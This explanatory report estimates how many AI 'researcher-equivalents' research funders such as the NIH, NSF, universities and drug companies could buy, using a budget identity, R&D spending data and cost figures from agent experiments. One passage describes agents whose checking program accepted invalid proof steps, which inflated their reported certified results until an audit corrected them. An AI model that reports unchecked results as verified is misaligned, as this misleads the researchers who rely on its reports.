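# Research budgets as a limit on how much AI research labor can be bought

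## What does it mean for a budget to limit AI research labor?

AI research labor is research work that AI systems do, such as reading papers, reasoning, writing code, proving theorems and drafting results. It costs money because the systems run on computing capacity ("compute") that someone has to buy or rent. A science agency, university or drug company can therefore use only as much of this labor as the systems' abilities and its own compute budget allow.

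Such labor is already sold to the public. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) describes giving groups of commercial AI agents a field to work in, access to its literature, and an instruction to make progress and not stop. Within a few weeks the agents had produced material for 45 possible papers in optimization theory and physical science, 22 of them as complete drafts. Gusev and Bernal Neira had found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, but they estimated that a full review would take them months. In one further area, catalysis, the agents produced only proposals for laboratory experiments, which nobody has run. At present, AI research labor roughly covers the thinking around an experiment, while running the experiment still takes equipment and usually people.

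### Who holds research budgets

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, publishes a standard definition of research and development (R&D) for statisticians. Its *Concepts and definitions for identifying R&D* (2015) divides R&D into basic research, which is done to gain knowledge with no particular use in mind; applied research, which has a practical aim; and experimental development, which turns knowledge into new products and processes. An R&D budget is the money an organization plans to spend on this work in a given period, usually a year. It has to cover salaries, equipment, materials and buildings as well as any compute.

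The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* sorts the organizations that perform R&D into businesses, government, higher education and private non-profits. Often one organization pays for research that another performs. When a national science agency gives a university laboratory a grant, the money appears in both the agency's budget and the university's research spending, so adding the two figures together counts it twice.

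A government R&D budget can also mean different things. According to the OECD's *Government budget allocations for R&D* (2015), some countries report outlays (money paid out), others authorizations (permission to spend) and others obligations (commitments to pay). An agency that has promised most of its money to multi-year grants can have a large budget but little left this year for anything new.

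### How organizations buy AI research labor

The simplest way to buy AI research labor is a subscription, a flat monthly fee for use up to some cap. AI companies also sell the same models at a metered price, charged per token. A token is the unit in which a language model reads and writes, roughly three quarters of a word. The two prices can differ widely. Gusev and Bernal Neira paid $800 a month for four subscriptions, but their usage in the first four weeks would have cost more than $15,000 at metered rates, according to a usage tracker. They point out that neither price is the cost of the computation. Some buyers have to pay the metered price, for privacy or because their institution's rules require it.

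An organization can instead rent machines by the hour, or buy them, and run a model that its developer has released for others to use. It then pays for the machines even when they are idle. Chips for this work cost tens of thousands of dollars each, according to *Our latest work*, a page from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware and prices. They also become outdated quickly. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did at its 2016 launch but is about 37 times more cost-effective. An organization that owns its machines gets none of that improvement until it replaces them.

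### Counting AI labor in researchers

Comparing AI labor with a human workforce requires a common unit. A researcher-equivalent is the amount of AI research labor that does the work one full-time human researcher would do in the same period. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) uses much the same measure, the number of remote human researchers who would make an equal contribution.

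The definition is hard to apply because AI companies sell tokens, and nobody knows how many tokens it takes to do a researcher's work. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* shows how widely estimates can vary. It starts from an estimate that OpenAI's models generate about 19 trillion tokens a day. People think at around 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens over an eight-hour day, and at that rate OpenAI could run about 80 million digital workers. But GPT-5, OpenAI's model at the time, typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour. At that rate, OpenAI could run only 2.4 to 24 million workers. Epoch AI combined the two methods into a median estimate of 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million, and this covers only tasks that AI could already do.

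In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) did the same calculation for AI research. They divided 10 trillion tokens a day by 500,000, the average number of tokens that models produced in research tasks of up to eight hours. This gave 20 million researchers, with an uncertainty of a factor of ten in either direction.

Better measurement would narrow these ranges, but some of the problem is the unit itself. It assumes that more researchers can make up for lower quality, and Chan and colleagues grant that even an extremely large number of mediocre researchers may not replace one genius. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then the world's strongest player, beat tens of thousands of people who voted on each move with advice from four world-class players. The number of tokens per researcher also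 depends on how good the researcher needs to be. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose and interpret experiments, ran Anthropic's Opus 5.0 at four levels of effort, and the model's results improved as it used more tokens.

Doubling research labor does not necessarily double progress. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, observes that a factory with twice the inputs can always make twice as many of the same goods, but when two research teams do the same work, the second result is mostly worthless. A number of researcher-equivalents is a rough count of labor, and it is probably best to trust only its order of magnitude.

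### The budget identity

The number of researcher-equivalents that a funder buys depends on three quantities:

N = sB / c

The number of researcher-equivalents is N = sB/c, where B is the yearly research budget, s is the compute share (the fraction of B that the funder spends on compute for AI research labor), and c is the cost of one researcher-equivalent for a year. This equation is true by definition, just as the fuel a driver buys equals the money spent divided by the price per liter.

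Suppose a funder has a budget of $1 billion and spends 1% of it on AI research labor. If a researcher-equivalent costs $10,000 a year, that $10 million buys 1,000 researcher-equivalents for a year. The funder's budget ceiling is the number it could buy if it spent as large a share of its budget as it could on AI research labor.

The compute share, s, includes only spending on compute that does a researcher's thinking. A physics department's spending on compute for simulations doesn't count towards s, because the simulations are experiments. Figures for s are scarce even where AI labor is most common. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) list how AI companies divide R&D spending among people, data, experiments and running models for research as one of the biggest unknowns in their field.

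The yearly cost c is the price of a token multiplied by the number of tokens a researcher-equivalent uses in a year, so any uncertainty about that number carries over to c. The cost also depends on which model the funder buys. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of a fixed level of performance on standard tests fell five- to tenfold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* puts the fall at about 13-fold a year since 2023. Yet over the period that Gundlach and colleagues studied, the cost of running the most capable models rose between threefold and 18-fold a year, because the models got bigger and reasoned at greater length. So c falls very fast for a funder content with last year's quality, but may not for one that always buys the best model. Even so, a more expensive model can cost less per researcher-equivalent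 if it does much more work.

To see how N changes over time, take logarithms of the identity, which gives ln N = ln s + ln B − ln c, and then differentiate with respect to time:

growth of N = growth of s + growth of B − growth of c

Adding and subtracting the yearly percentages works for changes of a few percent, but multiplying ratios is safer for large changes. If the invented funder's budget rises 3% in a year while c falls fivefold, N rises by a factor of 1.03 × 5, or 5.15. If c stays flat, N rises 3%. Raising s from 1% to 50% would alone increase N 50-fold. The table shows the funder's figures for three years, with the budget growing 3% a year.

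| Year | s stays at 1%, c flat | s stays at 1%, c falls fivefold a year | s jumps to 50% in year 1, c flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 1,030 | 5,150 | 51,500 |
| 2 | 1,061 | 26,523 | 53,045 |
| 3 | 1,093 | 136,591 | 54,636 |

Moving half the budget into compute produces a 50-fold gain in the first year and almost none afterwards. The funder cannot repeat the move, because the compute share s is now 50% and can only double once more. Another 50-fold increase would take about 132 years if the budget grew 3% a year and c stayed flat, but less than two and a half years if c fell fivefold a year.

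### Limits on level and limits on growth

"Research budgets limit AI labor" can be a claim about level, meaning that a funder cannot afford more than some number of researcher-equivalents at a given date and given prices. It can also be a claim about growth, meaning that this number cannot rise faster than some rate. Either limit can be tight without the other. For example, a funder may be able to afford few researcher-equivalents now but five times as many each year, or many now but barely more each year.

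The distinction matters for reading forecasts of AI labor, many of which include no budget. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that if current trends continue until AI contributes as much to research as people do, AI research effort would keep growing at least 25-fold a year. Total research effort today grows by less than 5% a year. Their figure multiplies a tenfold yearly gain in how efficiently models run by a 2.5-fold yearly growth in the compute available to run them. In the identity, the efficiency gain belongs in c, and any customer benefits from it if sellers pass it on. The growth in compute comes mostly from additional machines, which someone has to pay for. An agency whose budget grows 3% a year and whose compute share stays constant would get the tenfold gain but very little of the growth in compute.

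Tenfold growth a year is still very fast, so a slow-growing budget does not by itself imply slow growth in AI labor. For the budget to limit that growth, c must also stop falling, or fall only for models that are no longer good enough for the work.

The physical supply of chips also limits how much AI research labor funders can buy, however much money they have. Epoch AI estimates that the memory in AI chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million agents at once on the most capable models. The invented funder's 1,000 researcher-equivalents are far below that limit. But c is fixed in the identity, which is reasonable only for one buyer among many. Epoch AI reports that demand for chips already exceeds supply, so if many research funders entered the market at once, they could push up the price for all of them.

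Modest increases in the research workforce may only keep progress at its current rate, so large multiples matter. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that research effort has risen substantially across industries, products and firms while research productivity has declined sharply. The regular doubling of computer chip density, for example, now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) quotes their estimate that research effort across the United States must double every 13 years just to keep income per person growing at a constant rate. That is about 5.5% a year, more than the invented funder manages when c is flat. Such data can be read differently, though. A chapter in an OECD book notes that constant research effort still brought constant absolute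 gains in crop yields, and that the decline appears when progress is measured as a percentage.

Whether budgets hold AI labor to modest multiples depends on how large B is for the funders in question, what c is at current prices, and how far s can rise before the funder runs short of money for laboratories, staff and existing commitments. It also depends on whether B changes when c falls. Suppose c falls fivefold. The invented funder could keep spending $10 million and get 5,000 researcher-equivalents, or spend $2 million and keep the 1,000 it has. It could also decide that research is worth buying in much larger amounts at the new price, and spend $50 million. Economists measure this response by the price elasticity of research demand, the percentage by which the amount of research bought rises when its price falls by one percent. The elasticity is zero if the funder buys the same amount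 of research and one if it keeps its spending constant. Cheaper research labor brings more money into research only if the elasticity is above one.

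## How much do research funders spend, and on what?

The world spent about $3.8 trillion on R&D in 2024, according to OECD (2026) estimates. The United States and China each spent about $1 trillion, and the European Union spent $0.6 trillion. The OECD converted currencies at purchasing-power parity (PPP), which is based on what each currency buys at home, rather than at market exchange rates.

Comparisons of how much research countries do usually use PPP, because a salary that looks small in dollars can still pay for a full-time scientist. PPP is a worse guide to how much compute countries could buy, because chips trade on a world market. At market exchange rates, China's R&D spending in 2024 was only about half that of the United States, and the EU's was 43% of the US level, compared with 60% at PPP. Converting just China's and the EU's spending at market rates would lower the world total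 to around $3.1 trillion.

Published totals also vary with the year and the price level. R&D World's *2026 Global R&D Funding Forecast* (2026) projects $4.43 trillion for the 40 largest R&D economies in 2026, again at PPP. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO, 2025) estimates $2.87 trillion for 2024, in 2015 prices. The order of the top two countries depends on how their spending is converted to a common price level. Hourihan, in *It's Official*, reports that China overtook the United States in 2024, with $1.03 trillion against $1.01 trillion. The OECD calculates that China would be at 90–95% of the US level with an older set of price comparisons.

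The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), a federal statistics office, publishes the most detailed figures for the United States. Its *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023* estimates that the country spent $993 billion on R&D in 2024. Two-thirds of that went to experimental development and 15% to basic research. Businesses paid for about three-quarters of the total. The federal government paid for about $186 billion in 2024 prices ($148 billion in 2017 prices). Federal laboratories used 43% of the federal money, universities 31% and businesses 19%.

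Government research budgets across the OECD fell 4.1% after inflation in 2024, whereas the budget of the invented funder in the previous section grew 3% a year. In the nine countries that had reported 2025 figures by March 2026, combined budgets fell by more than 5%, and the US budget fell 7.9%. Total R&D in OECD countries still grew 2.6% after inflation in 2024, but businesses carry out 73% of it.

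### Agencies, universities and drug companies

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US agency for biomedical research, has about $47.5 billion for fiscal 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service briefing *NIH Indirect Costs Policy for Research Grants* (2026). Nearly 83% of this, or about $39 billion, supports research and training at outside institutions such as universities and medical centers. The US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds most other fields of basic science, has about $8.75 billion.

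In Europe, most public research money comes from national governments. EU governments budgeted €130.2 billion for R&D in 2025, 2.4% more than the year before, according to Eurostat, the EU's statistics office. The EU's own program, Horizon Europe, has about €95 billion for 2021 to 2027, or roughly €13.5 billion a year. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder in Britain, has roughly £9 billion a year.

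US universities spent $117.6 billion on R&D in fiscal 2024, but much of this money is also counted in agency budgets. NCSES's *Higher education R&D expenditures, by source of funds, R&D field* attributes $64.7 billion to the federal government and $30.2 billion to the universities themselves. The universities' share includes $7.1 billion in unreimbursed overhead on projects funded by others. Universities spent $21.3 billion on research they chose and financed themselves, which is probably the money they could redirect most freely.

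The 16 largest drug companies spent $159.1 billion on R&D in 2025, 3.6% less than in 2024, according to BioSpace's *Pharma R&D Spend Drops 3.6% as Pipeline Prioritizations Take Shape*. Johnson & Johnson spent $14.7 billion, AstraZeneca $14.2 billion, Pfizer $10.2 billion and Bristol Myers Squibb just under $10 billion. Drug companies' R&D figures include accounting losses on failed drugs, which are not money they could spend on compute. GSK's 2025 figure includes a $631 million loss on one abandoned cancer drug. AbbVie's reported R&D fell 29%, but its spending excluding such a charge rose by $1 billion.

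### What the money buys

Universities spend most of their research money on people and overhead. NCSES's *Higher education R&D expenditures at institutions in the standard form survey population* breaks down the $117.6 billion they spent in fiscal 2024. Salaries, wages and benefits took 44%, indirect costs 22%, equipment 3% and software 0.2% ($249 million). Universities passed 9% on to partner organizations, and 22% went to other direct costs, a mixed category that includes supplies and travel.

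This pattern has hardly changed since 2010, when pay took 42% and equipment 3.5%. Software spending grew fastest between 2020 and 2024, rising 57% while total spending rose 36%, but it started from a very small base. The survey has no separate category for compute. Universities may report some purchases of AI services under software and others under the mixed category, so compute's share of their spending could be well above 0.2% without the survey showing it.

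Overhead takes a larger part of NIH grants than of university research as a whole. Of the $34 billion that the NIH awarded in fiscal 2025, $9.5 billion, or 28%, went to indirect costs, CRS reports. (The rules on how universities charge overhead also affect which compute they can buy, a matter for a later section.)

Companies spend a larger share of their R&D money on people than universities do. NCSES's *Business Enterprise Research and Development Survey aggregate estimates* covers $681 billion that companies paid for R&D in the United States in 2023. About 66% of it went to people, with 50% for salaries, wages and benefits, 12% for stock-based pay and 4% for temporary staff. Equipment and facilities, including purchases, rent and depreciation, took about 7%. Materials and contract research each took a little over 5%.

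Replacing an engineer who is paid partly in stock frees less cash for compute than the company records as R&D expense for that engineer, because the company doesn't pay out cash for the shares. It could sell the shares to investors instead, but that is a different decision from moving money within a budget.

NCSES's *Business R&D Performance in the United States Increases to $722 Billion* classes 79% of business R&D as development and only 6% as basic research. Software accounted for about $286 billion of the $635 billion in R&D that companies both paid for and carried out themselves, though NCSES had to fill in many missing answers to get that figure. According to R&D World, Alphabet and Meta together spend nearly as much on R&D as the ten largest drug companies combined. Some of the world's biggest research budgets therefore already belong to companies that build AI.

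Drug companies spend most of their research money on clinical trials. The most useful breakdown is in PhRMA (2022), the US drug industry trade group's survey of its members, which spent $102.3 billion on research in 2021. Only 14.7% went to preclinical work, which is everything before human testing. The three phases of trials that a drug normally goes through before approval took 49%, and Phase III, the last and largest, took 29% alone. Trials after approval took another 13%, and the approval process took 5%. The companies did not assign the remaining 18% to any stage. These figures are five years old and the split may have changed, but only a large shift would stop trials from being the largest cost.

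### How much of it pays for thinking

AI labor could first replace the thinking that research budgets pay for, but none of these surveys directly measures spending on it. They record what people earn but not how they spend their time, so any estimate has to combine the pay data with a guess about the share of time spent thinking.

The business survey helps somewhat with the guess. Companies had the equivalent of 1.95 million full-time R&D staff in the United States in 2023. Two-thirds of them (1.3 million) were researchers, and the rest were technicians and support staff. Suppose researchers earn two-thirds of the pay and do all the thinking. Then thinking accounts for two-thirds of R&D pay if they spend all their time on it, and one-third if they spend half their time on it.

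For companies, where people cost 66% of the R&D budget, this gives a range of 22–44%. The true figure may be somewhat higher, since researchers usually earn more than technicians. It must also vary widely between companies, because nearly all of a software developer's work counts as thinking, while an engineer at an aircraft manufacturer may spend weeks working at a test stand.

Pay is 48% of universities' spending, excluding money passed on to partners, and the same method gives an estimate of 16–32%. This uses industry's time split, which is questionable because graduate students and postdocs, whom a company might class as researchers, do much of the bench work in university laboratories. That pushes the estimate down for biology and chemistry. In mathematics and theoretical physics, which have no bench work, nearly all the pay goes to thinking. University pay also funds the training of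 new scientists, which AI labor doesn't replace.

The shares for an NIH grant are about the same. Overhead takes 28% of the award. If universities divide the rest as they divide their direct costs in general, pay is about 46% of the award and thinking is 15–31%, or $6–12 billion of the $39 billion the NIH spends outside the agency. NSF, Horizon Europe and UKRI fund many similar projects, so their shares are probably similar, although money for large facilities such as telescopes would lower them.

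The estimate for drug companies needs a different method because the available data are broken down by stage of development. If thinking accounts for half of preclinical and approval costs, and for 5% to 25% of all other costs because someone has to design trials, analyze the results and write them up, then it accounts for 14% to 30% of the total. These assumptions are weaker than those for universities, and the upper end assumes that thinking is a quarter of the cost of a clinical trial. Most of a trial's cost probably comes from recruiting, treating and monitoring patients.

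The compute share, s, could exceed these shares if a funder also took money from equipment or supplies, but that would leave less money for experiments. The estimates show roughly how much a funder could move to compute while leaving its laboratories, trials and overhead as they are.

### Science budgets beside the market for compute

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to spend $720–740 billion on capital investments in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), an analyst's tally of the companies' own forecasts. Amazon's share is about $220 billion and Microsoft's is about $170 billion. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports the same figures for these two companies. Most of the money is for data centers and their equipment.

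The table sets these investments beside the research budgets. Many of the rows overlap, so they do not add up to a meaningful total.

| Budget | Yearly amount | Year | Rough share for thinking | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World R&D | $3.8 trillion (PPP) | 2024 | | OECD |
| R&D in 40 largest economies, forecast | $4.43 trillion (PPP) | 2026 | | R&D World |
| China, all R&D | $1.03 trillion (PPP) | 2024 | | Hourihan |
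| United States, all R&D | $993 billion | 2024 | | NCSES |
| US companies' spending on domestic R&D | $681 billion | 2023 | 20–45% | NCSES |
| US federal R&D funding | about $186 billion | 2024 | | NCSES, converted to 2024 prices |
| EU governments' R&D budgets | €130.2 billion | 2025 | | Eurostat |
| 16 largest drug companies | $159.1 billion | 2025 | 15–30% | BioSpace; share from PhRMA data |
| US universities | $117.6 billion | Fiscal 2024 | 15–30% | NCSES |
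| NIH | $47.5 billion | Fiscal 2026 | 15–30% of outside awards | CRS |
| NSF | $8.75 billion | Fiscal 2026 | probably similar | Congressional appropriation |
| Horizon Europe | about €13.5 billion | Average, 2021–27 | probably similar | EU long-term budget |
| UKRI | about £9 billion | Recent years | probably similar | UKRI budget |
| Capital spending of four technology companies | $720–740 billion | 2026 | | Fitzgerald |

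All US federal R&D funding and the R&D spending of the 16 largest drug companies total about $345 billion, less than half of what the four companies are investing. The four spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $2.3 billion a day. At that rate, they spend the equivalent of the NIH's annual budget in three weeks and the NSF's in under four days. The gap is widening quickly, since their third-quarter spending was 84% higher than a year earlier, and Fitzgerald thinks they are likely to spend a combined trillion dollars in 2027.

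The comparison is a little unfair to the science agencies, because capital spending pays for machines that last several years, while a research funder would normally rent them by the hour or pay by the token. Google put about 65% of its technical infrastructure spending last quarter into servers and networking equipment, which it expects to use for six years. If the same were true of all $730 billion, the four companies would buy about $475 billion of such equipment this year, or about $79 billion for each year of use. (This is somewhat too high, because about a third of Amazon's capital spending last quarter was outside its cloud business.) A renter would also have to pay for electricity, buildings and the seller's profit. The equipment alone would still cost more per year of use than the NIH's entire annual budget.

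If US universities moved all the money they now spend on thinking into compute, they would spend roughly $18–35 billion a year on it, or 2–5% of the four companies' capital spending. That is unlikely to change the price of compute much, so it is reasonable to treat c, the yearly cost of a researcher-equivalent, as given when working out what a university or science agency could afford.

The same assumption does not hold for business R&D as a whole. US companies spend somewhere between $150 billion and $300 billion a year on the thinking part of research, equal to 20–40% of the four companies' capital spending. If they moved most of that money into compute within a year or two, they could raise the price of compute for universities and agencies as well as for themselves.

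## How many researcher-equivalents could that money buy?

The answer depends mostly on c, the yearly cost of one researcher-equivalent. Nobody sells research labor by that unit, so the closest we can get to c is to take what somebody paid for a piece of AI research and judge how much human work it was equivalent to. Only a few such costs are public.

### The agent-swarm experiment

The most useful cost figure comes from an experiment in which Gusev and Bernal Neira, two researchers at Purdue University, ran groups of commercial AI agents. The agents chose their own problems within a topic or field, and could find more papers and install software as needed. An agent with no memory of the work had to review each result. The researchers supplied no scientific ideas, but they decided when to ask for a paper or a formal proof and when to end a run. They call their method brute-force and did not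 try to make it efficient, so a better-designed setup might produce the same output for less money.

Most of the runs used Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, among the best models sold to the public in September 2026. Thousands of agents took part, all on one machine. Of the 45 potential papers, 22 are complete drafts, nine share a single summary document, and 14 exist only as notes. Optimization theory accounts for 37 of the 45, so the experiment is mainly evidence about a mathematical field where a computer can check much of the work.

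The researchers had read only part of this output. Lean, a program that verifies a proof step by step, had accepted some of the results, but the researchers had not yet confirmed that the formal statements match what the drafts claim. First counts may also be too high. In one case, the agents initially reported certified bounds for 269 of 289 test problems, but a later audit, also by agents, found that their checking program had accepted invalid steps. A recheck confirmed only 188 of the bounds, and further work raised the number to 203.

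The four $200-a-month subscriptions cost $9,600 a year. If usage continued at the pace of the first four weeks, the same work would cost at least $195,000 a year at metered prices, about 20 times as much.

The gap probably has several causes. Many subscribers pay a flat fee for more than they use, whereas this experiment kept hitting its usage caps. One provider also reset its caps repeatedly during the experiment, so the subscriptions bought more that month than they normally would. The metered price includes the seller's profit on every token. The computation itself likely cost something between the subscription price and the metered price.

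The metered price is a better guide than the subscription price to what a large funder would pay. The researchers estimate that their runs spent most of their time waiting for usage caps to reset, and AI companies would have little reason to keep the fee at $200 if every customer used a plan this heavily. A large funder could probably negotiate a discount on the metered price.

To get c from either yearly figure, we need to know how many researchers' work the swarm did, which may have been many or less than one. Gusev and Bernal Neira write that a typical researcher in their fields publishes a few papers a year, mostly with coauthors. Suppose a few means three. If the swarm kept up its own pace for a year, it would produce 585 potential papers, and c would then depend on how many of them are as good as a human researcher's.

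| Share of potential papers that count | Human researchers matched | c at the metered price | c at the subscription price |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 195 | $1,000 | $49 |
| One in ten | about 20 | $10,000 | $490 |
| One in a hundred | about 2 | $100,000 | $4,900 |
| One in a thousand | about 0.2 | $1 million | $49,000 |

One in a thousand looks too pessimistic, since the partial check found no major scientific error. But the top row is too optimistic. A correct result can still be unimportant, and the agents may have started with the easiest open problems in each field. If so, their pace would fall. Writing papers is also only part of what a researcher does.

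### Other bills for AI research

The largest purchase of AI research labor with a public token count produced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how about 10,000 agents, running on an unreleased model, proved in 88 hours that a fluid's speed can grow without bound in finite time even when the force on the fluid is smooth. Checking the proof in Lean took another 17 hours. The agents used about 130 billion output tokens, which are the tokens a model writes rather than reads.

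OpenAI did not give a dollar cost, and outside estimates vary widely. OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for its best public model, according to its *GPT-6 Astra*. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, Willison (2026) applied that output price to all 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on this and several other problems, for a total of $15 million. The Navier–Stokes share would be $6.5 million. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite another estimate of several million to about ten million dollars at list prices, along with a guess that OpenAI's own computing cost was near $1 million. A headline in Latent Space's *OpenAI reports Navier-Stokes singularity find in 88 hours* puts the figure above $40 million.

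Much of the disagreement probably comes from input tokens, which OpenAI did not report. *How are AI agents spending your tokens?* (Smith, 2026) explains that an agent rereads its instructions and everything it has done so far before each new step. In the coding tasks it describes, this rereading cost more than the writing. The unreleased model might also have sold for more than Astra, since OpenAI describes it as significantly more capable.

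If all 10,000 agents worked for the full 88 hours, each wrote about 150,000 tokens an hour, which would cost roughly $7.40 at Astra's price. A human working year is about 2,000 hours, so an agent that matched one mathematician hour for hour would cost about $15,000 a year. If the total bill were $40 million, the same agent would cost $91,000 a year.

Cost per result varies far more than cost per hour. In the same project, nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to settle a similar question about the Euler equations, the version of Navier–Stokes without viscosity. If they used tokens at the same rate as the larger group, their output cost about $37,000. At the low end, an Anthropic model wrote about 31 million tokens in August 2026 on the way to an intermediate result on the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. At Astra's price, those tokens would cost about $1,600. These figures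 cover only successes, and a funder would also have to pay for failed attempts. More than half of the tokens in OpenAI's project went to problems other than Navier–Stokes.

Ordinary academic users can also run up large bills. Nature's *AI bills can be as big as a postdoc salary* (2026) reports that James Zou, who leads a laboratory on AI for science at Stanford University, says he spent "well over US$100,000" on AI in the past year. He mentions coding, analysis and literature summaries as uses. The article's comparison with a postdoc covers the size of the bill but not the amount of work done, so it doesn't give a value for c. But Zou's spending shows that at least one scientist thought the tools were worth $100,000 that he could have spent in many other ways.

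A few companies sell finished research by the run. Edison Scientific charges $200 a run for Kosmos, an agent that analyzes a customer's data (*Announcing Kosmos*). According to Digital Watch's *AI Scientist Kosmos links every conclusion to code and citations*, almost 80% of the agent's conclusions were correct in internal tests, and early users estimated that one run replaces about six months of human work. Taken literally, that estimate makes c $400 a year.

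That figure is hard to believe. The estimate comes from users of a new product, complex questions may need several runs, and a fifth of the conclusions are wrong and someone has to find them. Edison Scientific also calls the price heavily discounted. It once offered $200 subscriptions with 650 credits a month, enough for three runs (*Get Edison*), but later withdrew them and replaced academics' monthly credits with a single grant (*Building AI Native Biopharma*). Launch prices are a poor basis for a budget covering several years.

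Tests of AI systems provide a different kind of cost figure, because they set every agent the same tasks. *PaperBench* asks an agent to replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) puts the cost of a full test at about $9,500, or $475 per paper attempted, including a computer to run the experiments and a model to grade the result. That figure is for o1, which is now an old model. The same article describes a 33-fold spread in cost between agent setups on identical tasks, and higher spending often didn't improve the results. On one test of web browsing, an agent that cost $1,577 scored 40%, while another scored 42% for $171. Smith reports that the cost can vary by up to 30 times even when the same agent repeats the same task. A funder could therefore pay far more than necessary for the same research.

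### A working range for c

Token counts provide a separate check on these bills. GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour, according to the Epoch AI figures quoted earlier. That is 200 million to 2 billion tokens over a 2,000-hour year. If Astra used as many and the seller charged the output price for all of them, a researcher-equivalent would cost $10,000 to $100,000 a year.

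This is close to the range from the Navier–Stokes run and to the two middle rows of the swarm table. All of these methods have the weakness of assuming that the AI can do the work, but their rough agreement makes $10,000 and $100,000 reasonable values to calculate with.

A cost of $1 million is plausible for hard problems. If the Navier–Stokes proof cost a customer $10 million and would otherwise have taken ten mathematicians a year, c was $1 million. The proof may well have been worth more than that, since the problem had been open for about 90 years. All three values of c exclude the cost of human review, which a later section covers.

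### Two price trends

These costs will change. The price of a fixed level of performance falls five- to tenfold each year, while the most capable models get more expensive to run. Gundlach and colleagues attribute about a threefold yearly fall to better algorithms and the rest of the decline to cheaper hardware and stronger competition among sellers.

Prices fell at very different rates around this average. On a test of graduate-level science questions, the price of the highest band of scores fell 31-fold a year, while that of the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. Research labor is closer to the high end, so its price may fall faster than average. But Gundlach and colleagues also calculate that about half of the progress on this test came with higher spending per question, so a funder that kept its spending per question constant would have seen scores improve at only about half the headline rate.

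Their price data end in November 2025. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives the same range, a fall of very roughly five- to tenfold a year. In one of its examples, a model in April 2025 needed about 43 million output tokens to solve 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, a newer model needed about 5 million. The newer model cost more per token, so the total cost fell only threefold in those eight months, or about fivefold a year. An older analysis, Epoch AI's *LLM inference price trends*, found that prices fell 9- to 900-fold a year. Epoch AI now considers that evidence less suitable, partly because it doesn't account for models that reason at length before answering.

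Model prices went both up and down within three weeks in September 2026. Astra went on sale at double the price of OpenAI's previous best model, according to Yotta Labs (2026), a company that rents out computing. OpenAI then released two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, at half the price of the ones they replaced. Sol costs a fifth as much per token as Astra. If Sol can do a given piece of research with the same number of tokens as Astra, c for that research drops from $10,000 to $2,000.

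The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that running costs will stay high, because recent training methods improve models mostly by letting them work at greater length, and the buyer pays for that length on every task. Epoch AI replies that the cost of a capability is high when it first appears and then falls. In its example, if the price fell tenfold a year, a task that cost $50,000 when an AI first managed it would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 the year after.

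Epoch AI's argument is stronger for researcher-equivalents. The unit is the work of one human researcher, which is a fixed standard, so once a model can meet it, c should follow the falling trend. But Epoch AI points out that small, cheap models tend to do better on tests than in less predictable work, so the measured decline may be too fast for research. A laboratory competing with others may also want more than a fixed standard. If its rivals use the newest model, a model of last year's quality might be cheap but not good enough to win a grant or a patent race.

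### Researcher-equivalents per budget

The next table shows a tenth of each budget from the previous section divided by each of the three values of c. Most of these funders probably spend more than a tenth of their budget on thinking, so in principle they could move that much without cutting their experiments.

| Funder | A tenth of the yearly budget | Bought at c = $10,000 | Bought at c = $100,000 | Bought at c = $1 million | Human research workforce (rough) |
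|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF | $875 million | 87,500 | 8,750 | 875 | 40,000 |
| NIH | $4.75 billion | 475,000 | 47,500 | 4,750 | 180,000 |
| US universities | $11.8 billion | 1.2 million | 118,000 | 11,800 | 520,000 |
| 16 largest drug companies | $15.9 billion | 1.6 million | 159,000 | 15,900 | |
| US companies | $68 billion | 6.8 million | 680,000 | 68,000 | 1.3 million |
| All US R&D | about $100 billion | 10 million | 1 million | 100,000 | 1.7 million |

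The workforce figures for companies are NCSES's count of full-time researchers. Including researchers at university and government laboratories, the national total is probably about 1.7 million. The figures for the NIH, NSF and universities are the pay in their research spending divided by $100,000 per person, a round number for a mix of professors, postdocs, students and technicians. These estimates are in full-time equivalents, so they are lower than the number of people who receive some grant money. They could easily be off by half.

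At $10,000 per AI researcher, a tenth of the budget buys two to six of them for every human researcher. That would be an enormous change for any of these organizations, though much smaller than the totals in the table might suggest. At $100,000, it buys one AI researcher for every two to five people. At $1 million, it adds only 2–6% to the workforce.

The ratios are similar for the NSF and for the whole country, even though one budget is more than a hundred times the other. To see why, divide the budget identity by the number of human researchers, H:

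N / H = s × (B / H) / c

The size of the budget cancels out, leaving the budget per researcher, which is about $220,000–260,000 for the NSF, NIH and universities, and $520,000 for companies. A richer funder can buy more AI labor, but it also has a larger workforce to multiply.
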